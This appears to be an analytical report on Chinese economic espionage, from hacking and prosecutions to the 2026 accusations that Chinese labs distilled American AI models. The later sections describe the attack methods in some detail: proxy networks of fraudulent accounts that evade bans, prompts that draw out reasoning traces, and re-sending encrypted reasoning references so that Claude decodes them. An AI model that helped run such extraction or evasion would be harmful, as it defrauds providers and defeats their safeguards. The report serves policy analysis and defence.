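Some of the hacking may also have continued undetected. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security, and "just intended to stop getting caught". Later indictments support this view. In 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble between 2011 and 2017. In 2018 they charged two men who allegedly worked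 with the ministry in a campaign that began around 2014. Those hackers broke into contractors that manage other companies' computers, then used the contractors' access to reach their customers. To a customer monitoring its own network, the intrusion would have looked like the contractor's work.

If American pressure caused the decline, hackers should have cut back less in other countries, which serve as a rough control group. FireEye reported a fall across the United States and 25 other countries combined, but did not publish separate trends. It did describe one group that apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 and went on to compromise others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Segal and Laskai report that Chinese attacks in Southeast Asia rose while those on American networks fell. This is the best evidence that American pressure mattered, though some of those attacks may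 have reflected regional disputes.

Most likely, the army did cut back on commercial theft, partly because the United States had exposed it and partly because Xi wanted control, while the ministry took over some of the work more quietly. This change was already under way before the pledge, which mostly confirmed it.

### The resurgence

American officials continued to describe the problem as smaller than before. In May 2017 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual assessment to senators and told them that private experts were seeing "significantly lower" volumes of Chinese activity than before the pledge (Coats, 2017). A year later the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) still put the volume below its earlier level. It added that most detected operations against private industry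 focused on defence contractors or on technology and communications firms that served government and business networks.

By November 2018 US officials had become more critical. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Bloomberg reported him as saying that hacking had increased over the previous year, and Reuters that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. The same month, the US Trade Representative described Chinese hacking as more frequent and more sophisticated. These statements are compatible because they use different starting points. If break-ins had fallen from 70 a month to five and then risen to 20, for example, there would have been both a large drop since 2015 and a recent increase.

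It was harder to show that China had broken its pledge. The Strategist found limited evidence of clear violations, since a hacker inside a defence contractor could be spying for the military. Segal and Laskai suggest that the hacking revived either because Beijing had never meant to stop or because it saw little reason to honour the agreement once Trump began imposing tariffs. The charges favour the first explanation, because prosecutors allege that the Boyusec employees and the ministry's hackers were hacking well before the tariffs.

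### Tariffs and the Phase One agreement

After the Section 301 findings, the Trump administration put a 25 per cent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods in July 2018, and by late 2019 its tariffs covered most imports from China. Several teams of economists found that American importers had paid nearly all the cost.

On 15 January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One agreement, which left most of the tariffs in place. Its first chapter deals with intellectual property and its second with technology transfer. China had already made several of the legal changes it promised.

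| What China promised | Chinese law | When |
|---|---|---|
| To treat hacking as a way of stealing trade secrets, and hold individuals liable as well as companies | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Amended April 2019 |
| To make the accused disprove theft once the owner has produced reasonable evidence | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Amended April 2019 |
| To stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology | Foreign Investment Law | Passed March 2019, in force January 2020 |
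| To let police investigate before the owner has proved a loss | Criminal Law | Amended December 2020, in force March 2021 |

The tariffs were already in force when China passed the 2019 laws and may well have hastened them. Beijing also had Chinese companies' own secrets to protect. In 2024 China's highest court ordered WM Motor, an electric-car start-up, to pay about 640 million yuan (roughly $90 million) to Geely, a larger Chinese carmaker, for stealing trade secrets. WM Motor had hired some 40 Geely employees, and the court applied the punitive damages introduced in 2019. The award shows that the law can impose heavy damages on a Chinese company that steals from another, but a suit by an American owner against a state-backed company would be a much harder test.

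Some of the promises led to less change in practice. In 2020, Chinese police and prosecutors lowered the threshold for opening a trade secret case from 500,000 yuan to 300,000, but the standard still depended largely on the size of the owner's loss or the illegal gain. The agreement also had a large gap, because China promised to punish hackers who steal trade secrets but did not repeat its 2015 promise that the government itself would refrain from such hacking.

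In May 2024 the US Trade Representative completed a review of the tariffs. It found that they had prompted some reforms, but that China had kept many of the practices behind the Section 301 case and had in some respects become more aggressive, including through hacking. These findings deserve some caution because the office was judging its own policy and wanted to keep the tariffs, but its conclusion that they had not stopped the theft went against its interest in showing that they had worked. After the review, the office raised tariffs on electric cars, solar cells and other goods. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into whether China had carried out the Phase One agreement.

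Company surveys cannot show whether the Phase One agreement made a difference. In the US-China Business Council's surveys, reported requests to transfer technology fell sharply between 2017 and 2019, before the agreement. Nobody could isolate its effect afterwards either, because China locked down Wuhan eight days after the signing. Travel between the two countries soon collapsed, which stopped many trade fairs, factory visits and job interviews.

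### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, the day the Justice Department announced its charges against Fujian Jinhua. He wanted prosecutors to prioritise Chinese trade secret theft, pool resources with the FBI, and look for "non-traditional collectors", officials' term for researchers and others who might pass on technology without being professional spies.

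The department justified this focus by saying that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some connection to China (Department of Justice (2021)). These percentages describe the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they would rise if the FBI investigated China more closely, even if the thefts did not change.

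The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021 three journalists, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, compiled their own list of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had failed to tell a university or grant agency about a Chinese post or payment. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, but that share makes the programme look weaker than it was, because many of the others were hackers in China whom American courts could not try.

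Some of the theft prosecutions ended in convictions. Prosecutors counted among the programme's results the conviction of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who tried to obtain GE's fan-blade methods. In 2021 a jury in Tennessee also convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of economic espionage for taking formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans. She planned to use the formulas at a new company in China.

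The academic cases went much worse. In a law review study, Rowe found that prosecutors had charged none of the professors with economic espionage. The best-known conviction was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his paid work for a university in Wuhan and for tax offences. He served two days in jail and six months under house arrest.

Several other cases failed. At the trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after Energy Department officials said the department had not required him to disclose the Chinese positions at issue. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas.

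The Committee of 100 (2021) argued that the China Initiative was doing unacceptable damage to innocent Chinese Americans. Its study by Andrew Kim estimated that up to one in three Asian Americans charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020 may have been falsely accused. This is an upper estimate because Kim inferred it from cases that ended without a conviction for espionage or another serious crime, and prosecutors sometimes fail to convict guilty people. Most of the cases also predate the initiative.

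On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the programme. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven its work, but that grouping the cases under one label had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. His division would supervise academic cases and check the evidence of intent, the importance of any false statement and the link to national or economic security.

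#### The effect on scientists

No one has shown whether the China Initiative reduced theft, but researchers have studied its effect on scientists of Chinese descent. A team from Princeton, Harvard and MIT, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used the addresses on published papers to find scientists who had left American institutions. The team reported that departures rose by 75 per cent after the programme began and reached 2,621 in 2021, according to 张 (2026), in *重启“中国行动计划”？*, a hostile commentary in a Chinese state newspaper. The team also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom some 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country and 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.

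The survey probably over-represents people with strong feelings about the subject, since they had more reason to answer it. The count of departures is harder to dismiss, but the pandemic, visa restrictions and better pay in China could all have raised it. Another team, led by Ruixue Jia, used a comparison group to study American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, began investigating grant-holders' foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists with collaborators in other countries, especially as measured by citations. This comparison is imperfect, because the pandemic disrupted joint work with China more than with most places, but it is much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

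If the prosecutions did drive scientists away, some of them took American know-how to China legally, so a programme meant to prevent technology transfer also caused it. Nobody has compared the value of that know-how with that of the thefts the programme may have deterred.

#### Attempts to revive it

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, told the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative. Representative Judy Chu and Senator Mazie Hirono had led a letter opposing the instruction (Chu and Hirono), and lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

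Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, reported that by June immigration lawyers and activists were saying the government had stepped up its pursuit of Chinese researchers anyway. Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, said that most of the new investigations had not led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). 张 quotes him as saying that officials now prefer civil suits, cancelled visas and questioning at the border. If he is right, the new campaign will be harder to judge than the old one, because these methods leave far fewer public records than a trial.

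### Google's redesign

In December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. Press accounts traced the break-in to an employee in China who clicked a link in an instant message. The linked page took over the employee's computer through a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. From there the intruders reached software developers' machines at Google's headquarters and copied code, reportedly including part of the system that checks users' passwords. They also tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists.

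Like most companies at the time, Google had put a strong barrier around its network and largely trusted whatever was inside, so an intruder who controlled one office computer could look for a way into the others. In 2011 Google's engineers began work on a replacement called BeyondCorp, in which a connection from the office network is trusted no more than one from outside. The industry calls this approach "zero trust".

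When a Google engineer tries to open a page of source code, the request goes to a gateway on the public internet, whether the engineer is in a café or at the office. The gateway first checks for a digital certificate that Google installs only on computers it manages. The engineer then signs in, and the system checks whether the computer has its latest security updates and whether the engineer's job requires that code. If all these checks pass, the gateway opens only that application. A hacker who takes over a receptionist's computer would get only what the receptionist is allowed to see.

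There is little evidence that such designs reduce losses, though one component, the physical security key, has done well. In early 2017 Google began requiring employees to sign in with one. More than a year later it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving away a password. A 2019 study by researchers at Google and two universities found that, for ordinary Google accounts, codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks, while security keys stopped all of them. The researchers compared protections over the same period, so a general drop in hacking cannot explain the difference. But they measured stolen accounts, and a company can lose its secrets in other ways.

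Claims about how much money better defences save usually rely on IBM's 2021 survey of data breaches. Companies with a mature zero-trust system reported an average cost of $3.28 million per breach, against $5.04 million for companies without one. The better-protected companies may also have had larger security teams or been better run. Because IBM surveyed only companies that had suffered a breach, it could not count the break-ins that a good design had prevented. Its figures mainly cover the expense of investigating a breach, notifying customers and losing business, so they are of very little use for estimating what a rival might gain from a stolen process or piece of code.

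Google's zero-trust redesign did not stop Linwei Ding, who had a company laptop, a valid account and a job that required the documents. Zero trust can limit how much any one insider sees, but it cannot detect when an authorised engineer is reading a file for a start-up in Beijing rather than for Google.

Outside attackers have adapted too. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that identify users to its systems. Identity checks offer little protection against forged passes, and the hackers used theirs to read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. A federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It also reported that Google's analysts had linked the hackers to the group behind the 2009 break-in.

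## Monitoring by AI companies and US agencies: copying through model outputs

An AI developer that wants to stop rivals from training on its model's answers has to identify those rivals among its paying customers. In February 2026, three American developers described what they had found, and US agencies later made their own accusations. Almost all of the evidence comes from records that only the accusers hold.

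### Anthropic's February findings

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of having more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of what the laboratories wanted concerned agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
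|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; marks for other answers; replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; coordination of tools | Account and network data; timing that matched its product plans |

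DeepSeek sent less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, but its requests were the most inventive. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, producing a reasoning trace. Others asked Claude to mark answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such marks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the student model for the better of its own answers. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer users away from those subjects.

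Moonshot spread its requests over hundreds of accounts of different types, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the match between the traffic and MiniMax's product plans is better evidence of copying.

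A single request from a distiller can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any business might want. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill.

Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attributions, and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors. Several clues pointing to the same laboratory are unlikely to be a coincidence. But Anthropic published no logs or account records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. The false accounts are also limited evidence of copying, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and an engineer there would have needed a false account even for ordinary work.

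### How the proxy networks work

Chinese laboratories usually reach Claude through a reseller's proxy network, or "transfer station". The reseller opens thousands of accounts with foreign telephone numbers and payment cards. A customer sends a request to the reseller's server, which passes it to Anthropic through one of the accounts and returns the answer. To Anthropic, the account may look like a small customer in Singapore. If Anthropic bans it, the reseller's software switches to another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillers' requests with unrelated ones.

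According to Lawfare, an American national security site, the resellers generate false documents to get past identity checks, and if those fail, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the verification in person.

Ordinary users account for some of this trade. Congressional investigators found vendors selling access to Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. People had also made about 11,000 copies of two public collections of the software that reroutes requests. These figures reflect demand in China for American models but do not measure distillation.

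### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI had made similar accusations 11 days before Anthropic, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions using third-party services that hid the source of requests. The employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report carried by Pakistan's The News. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times reported. The company was more careful about the distillation itself, describing activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as quoted by Defense One (2026).

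The same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, as Lawfare noted. The attackers tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google did not blame a Chinese company, and said such attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world. In April, Yusuf Mahmood, a policy analyst at the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies. His claim about Google went further than the evidence Google had published.

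OpenAI's account of the methods supports Anthropic's, and the two companies are competitors with separate records. Google's account shows that others besides Chinese laboratories copy models through their outputs.

### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are based on the assumption that the campaigns dated May to July lasted the full three months.

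| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total, about 190 million, is nearly 12 times the February figure, but the difference is not a reliable measure of how much distillation grew. Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime, and the February findings did not include Alibaba, which accounts for four-fifths of the new total.

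Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Anthropic said the results went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, but did not explain how it traced them there. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which shows how hard it can be to tell whose request a proxy is passing on.

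Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic tries to withhold. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the full reasoning, and the customer's program sends it back with the next request so that Claude can reuse its earlier reasoning. The two laboratories saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into text.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. DeepSeek's relayed requests included working passwords for a Russian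 government database. This is some evidence that the laboratories were acting on their own, because a campaign under close state control would be unlikely to have sent such material to an American company.

Other laboratories obtained transcripts without prompting Claude themselves. SenseTime bought exchanges from vendors who had recorded other people's use of the model. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax created the service to harvest users' exchanges, which is plausible, although MiniMax could also have been reselling Claude for profit.

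The exchanges counted in September include several activities. Some produced reasoning traces, and others answered a customer's question. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their own training systems, much as American programmers do. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges it sent in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

### Washington's response

In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (16 April 2026), the House Select Committee on China said it wanted the Justice and Commerce departments to treat copying through model outputs as industrial espionage. It acknowledged using "steal" broadly, to include some conduct that exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". The committee concluded that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported chip-making equipment, foreign chips and capabilities stolen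 from American laboratories, but it did not separate the contribution of distillation from the rest.

A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies the memorandum that accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying. He named no companies. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and consider ways to hold the distillers accountable. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes his view that such "fragile foundations" should worry their makers. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis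 to Deterrence*.

In the summer Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates the accusation to July, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June. July is more likely, because Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model in question, on July 16.

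#### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, and they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

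The agencies based this last claim on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that a company wanted the outputs, but it doesn't show what the company's models would have been like without them. The agencies may have secret evidence on that point. They publicly listed which American models each company had used and for what, and some of the entries are puzzling.

The agencies named 12 American models that DeepSeek had allegedly used to train its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period given. DeepSeek did release updated versions of V3 and R1 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek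 used distillation to build the original R1.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on, so training on its outputs would be authorised. The agencies also said that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had good reason to mention this, but its September account of Moonshot said instead that the vast majority of the relayed requests had gone to its Opus models. The accusation about Kimi K3 may well be right, but nobody has published the evidence for it.

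#### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data acquired by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the most pointed criticism in their advisory, because the figure had persuaded investors that frontier AI could be cheap. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January 2025.

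DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying the hours its chips spent training V3, the model underneath R1, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that DeepSeek expressly excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not the full cost of developing a frontier model, with or without distillation.

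Buying the outputs would have added little to the $5.6 million figure. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 5 billion tokens would have cost $75,000. If distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, it did so by replacing research and expert-written examples, and the $5.6 million was not meant to cover the research anyway. The agencies were right to warn against the figure, but the reason they gave was minor.

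#### Sanctions and laws

By mid-October the accusations had led to no sanctions. The Commerce Department had not put any company on its Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to anyone on that list. Zhipu and SenseTime were already on it for other reasons, but according to Anthropic's evidence, both still used Claude's outputs.

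The bill aimed most directly at the practice is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April. It would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, require a public list of them, and allow but not require the president to freeze their assets. Just Security defends that discretion as a source of bargaining power. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories, and seven months of accusations without penalties have not contradicted that view.

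Two other proposals would restrict the use of Chinese models instead. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would ban them from federal agencies. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban many Chinese models from the Pentagon, along with any model substantially distilled from them. Zhou reported that neither was yet law.

American developers have also been slow to share what they know with each other. They exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that sharing details of suspicious accounts could break competition law. An article in Just Security argues that sharing limited to such details would probably be lawful, and calls on the government to confirm this.

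### Chinese documents and the Chengdu talks

In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in Chinese and English, to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper written with the food-delivery company Meituan, researchers used GPT-4o to produce plans for teams of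 programming agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans to organise such work.

This evidence is valuable because the authors had no interest in supporting an American accusation. They treated the use of outputs from American models as normal and published the details. But the papers mostly concern small or specialised models. They do not show what went into the flagship models of DeepSeek or Moonshot, and they contain no evidence of stolen cards or false accounts. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

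The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. They are consistent with the three agencies' view that Beijing probably knew about the practice, but are not nearly enough to show that Beijing ordered it.

In Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting outputs from American models might in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to one unnamed American official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it did constitute theft, but made no firm commitments. If this account is accurate, they were more accommodating in private than China's commerce ministry was in public the same month, when it said the accusations lacked any evidence.

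### How much distillation explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

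The number of exchanges does not show how much a student model learned. MiniMax sent almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but that does not mean it gained 90 times as much. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February findings contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But later stages of training need far less material. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples in one late stage of training R1, so 150,000 good ones could make a real difference there.

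The laboratories' persistence is better evidence that the outputs are useful. They paid for access and built new routes when Anthropic closed the old ones, which they would hardly have done for material of little value. An article in Just Security draws the same conclusion but adds that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The article supports sanctions against the laboratories, so this caveat carries some weight.

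There are also good reasons to think Chinese laboratories did much of the work themselves. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, but OpenAI did not show customers o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and other researchers soon got it to work on small models. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the last stage of training the base model, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. This denial covers only one stage of training and comes from the company accused of copying.

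Kimi K3 is a harder case for the sceptics. When Moonshot released it, it ranked third on a broad index of AI ability, behind Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Taboga. A laboratory that trained its model on Fable's outputs might be expected to finish just behind Fable, but so might one with excellent engineers and a very large model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

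The accusers' interests matter here too. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and Chinese laboratories' quick progress had looked like evidence that the controls were failing. In February it argued that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale required advanced chips. That could be true, but the argument would support export controls whether Chinese progress was slow or fast, since slow progress would show that the controls work and fast progress would show that more are needed to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with laboratories that charge less or give their models away. Chinese developers, meanwhile, want credit for their own inventions.

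Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the harvested exchanges and comparing the results. Only the accused laboratories could do this for their own models, although experiments on smaller student models give some idea of what transfers. On present evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese laboratories time, especially on coding and agents, but the accusers have published nothing that supports the stronger terms "main reason" and "core".

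### Whether it is theft in law

No court has yet decided whether a rival laboratory may train on outputs it obtained against the developer's wishes. The answer is likely to depend on how the laboratory got them.

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, because both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. But the person who accepted the terms may have been a reseller using a false name, and the laboratory accused of copying could reply that it never agreed to the terms. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that amounts to a ban on copying. The lyrics website Genius lost a case against Google on this ground in 2022. Genius had hidden a pattern of apostrophes in its transcriptions and found the same pattern in Google's search results, but an appeals court held that copyright law alone governed the copying, and Genius did not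 own the copyright in the songs. An AI developer facing this defense would answer that its terms regulate the use of a paid service, and that laboratories broke them by lying about who they were.

Copyright is the weakest claim, because a model's answers usually do not qualify for it and OpenAI's terms give customers any rights that do exist in the outputs.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for a bribe had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. A customer with a genuine account who trains a model on another model's answers is in a similar position. A laboratory that is banned and returns under a false name faces a much greater legal risk. In 2016 an appeals court found that Power Ventures,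 a start-up, had broken the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address.

Using stolen cards and stolen API keys, as Anthropic says the proxy networks do, is plainly criminal. The reseller would be easier to prosecute than the laboratory, because prosecutors would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the theft. General fraud law might also apply to the laboratory. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar did not mean to cause a financial loss, so paying for the model's answers would not necessarily be a defence. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that those answers count as property.

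A 2020 appeals court ruling would help a developer claim trade secret protection for a model's ordinary answers, even though customers receive them openly. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes online, and a competitor used a program to copy millions of them. The court said that no single quote was secret, but that taking enough of them could amount to taking the database behind them. A judge might not accept the comparison, because a model is not a database and a student model reproduces only some of the original model's behaviour.

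The claim is much stronger for hidden reasoning. Anthropic encrypts Claude's full reasoning and gives customers only a summary, which looks like a reasonable step to keep it secret. A laboratory that tricks the model into revealing the full reasoning gets something that Anthropic never offered for sale. This is an American developer's best chance to argue "theft" in court, though "fraud" is more accurate for most of what the developers have described.

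### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people found it hard to sympathise with the American companies, which had trained their own models on other people's books, articles and pictures, often without asking. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic made its accusation five months after agreeing to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books in bulk. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. CyberScoop noted that artists, authors and media organisations were suing other American developers over their training data.

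The usual reply is that the cases differ in two ways. American developers mostly collected material that anyone could read, while the distillers used false identities to get past a ban. A distiller also makes a direct substitute for the product it learned from, while a chatbot does not replace the novels it was trained on.

Neither difference is clear-cut. Authors and illustrators say that AI models compete with them, and developers have also ignored terms of service. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to obtain training text, although YouTube's rules restrict such use.

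The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic suggests a consistent way to treat both practices. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. If the same distinction between learning from material and how it was obtained applied to distillation, a laboratory could learn from a rival's answers but would be responsible for the stolen cards and false names it used to get them.

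The charge of hypocrisy is a good answer to the claim that learning from a model's outputs is theft in itself, because American developers can hardly maintain that claim while defending their own use of other people's writing. It does little to answer the accusations of fraud, since Anthropic's use of pirated books did not give anyone the right to open accounts with a stranger's credit card.

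## Experiments and deployed defences against distillation

Researchers outside the accused laboratories can study distillation on small models by training one student on a teacher's ordinary answers and another on answers that a defence has altered. American developers have also deployed defences on their own platforms and published figures on how well they work. The experiments are mostly discouraging, but the companies report very good results.

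### How much a student learns

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama model on school mathematics. It solved 0.76 per cent of the problems before any extra training, 3.43 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on step-by-step traces from frontier models.

The student trained on bare answers had seen plenty of correctly presented ones and still got about 97 problems in 100 wrong, which rules out the explanation that the untrained model failed because it did not know how to set out an answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes, so a small one that has to give the total immediately usually can't complete the whole calculation. Training on the traces teaches it to write down intermediate results and build on them.

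The traces may not have taught Llama much mathematics. Its original training probably included many worked problems, and some of the improvement likely came from ability it already had but did not use. A laboratory that already trains good reasoning models would gain less from someone else's traces.

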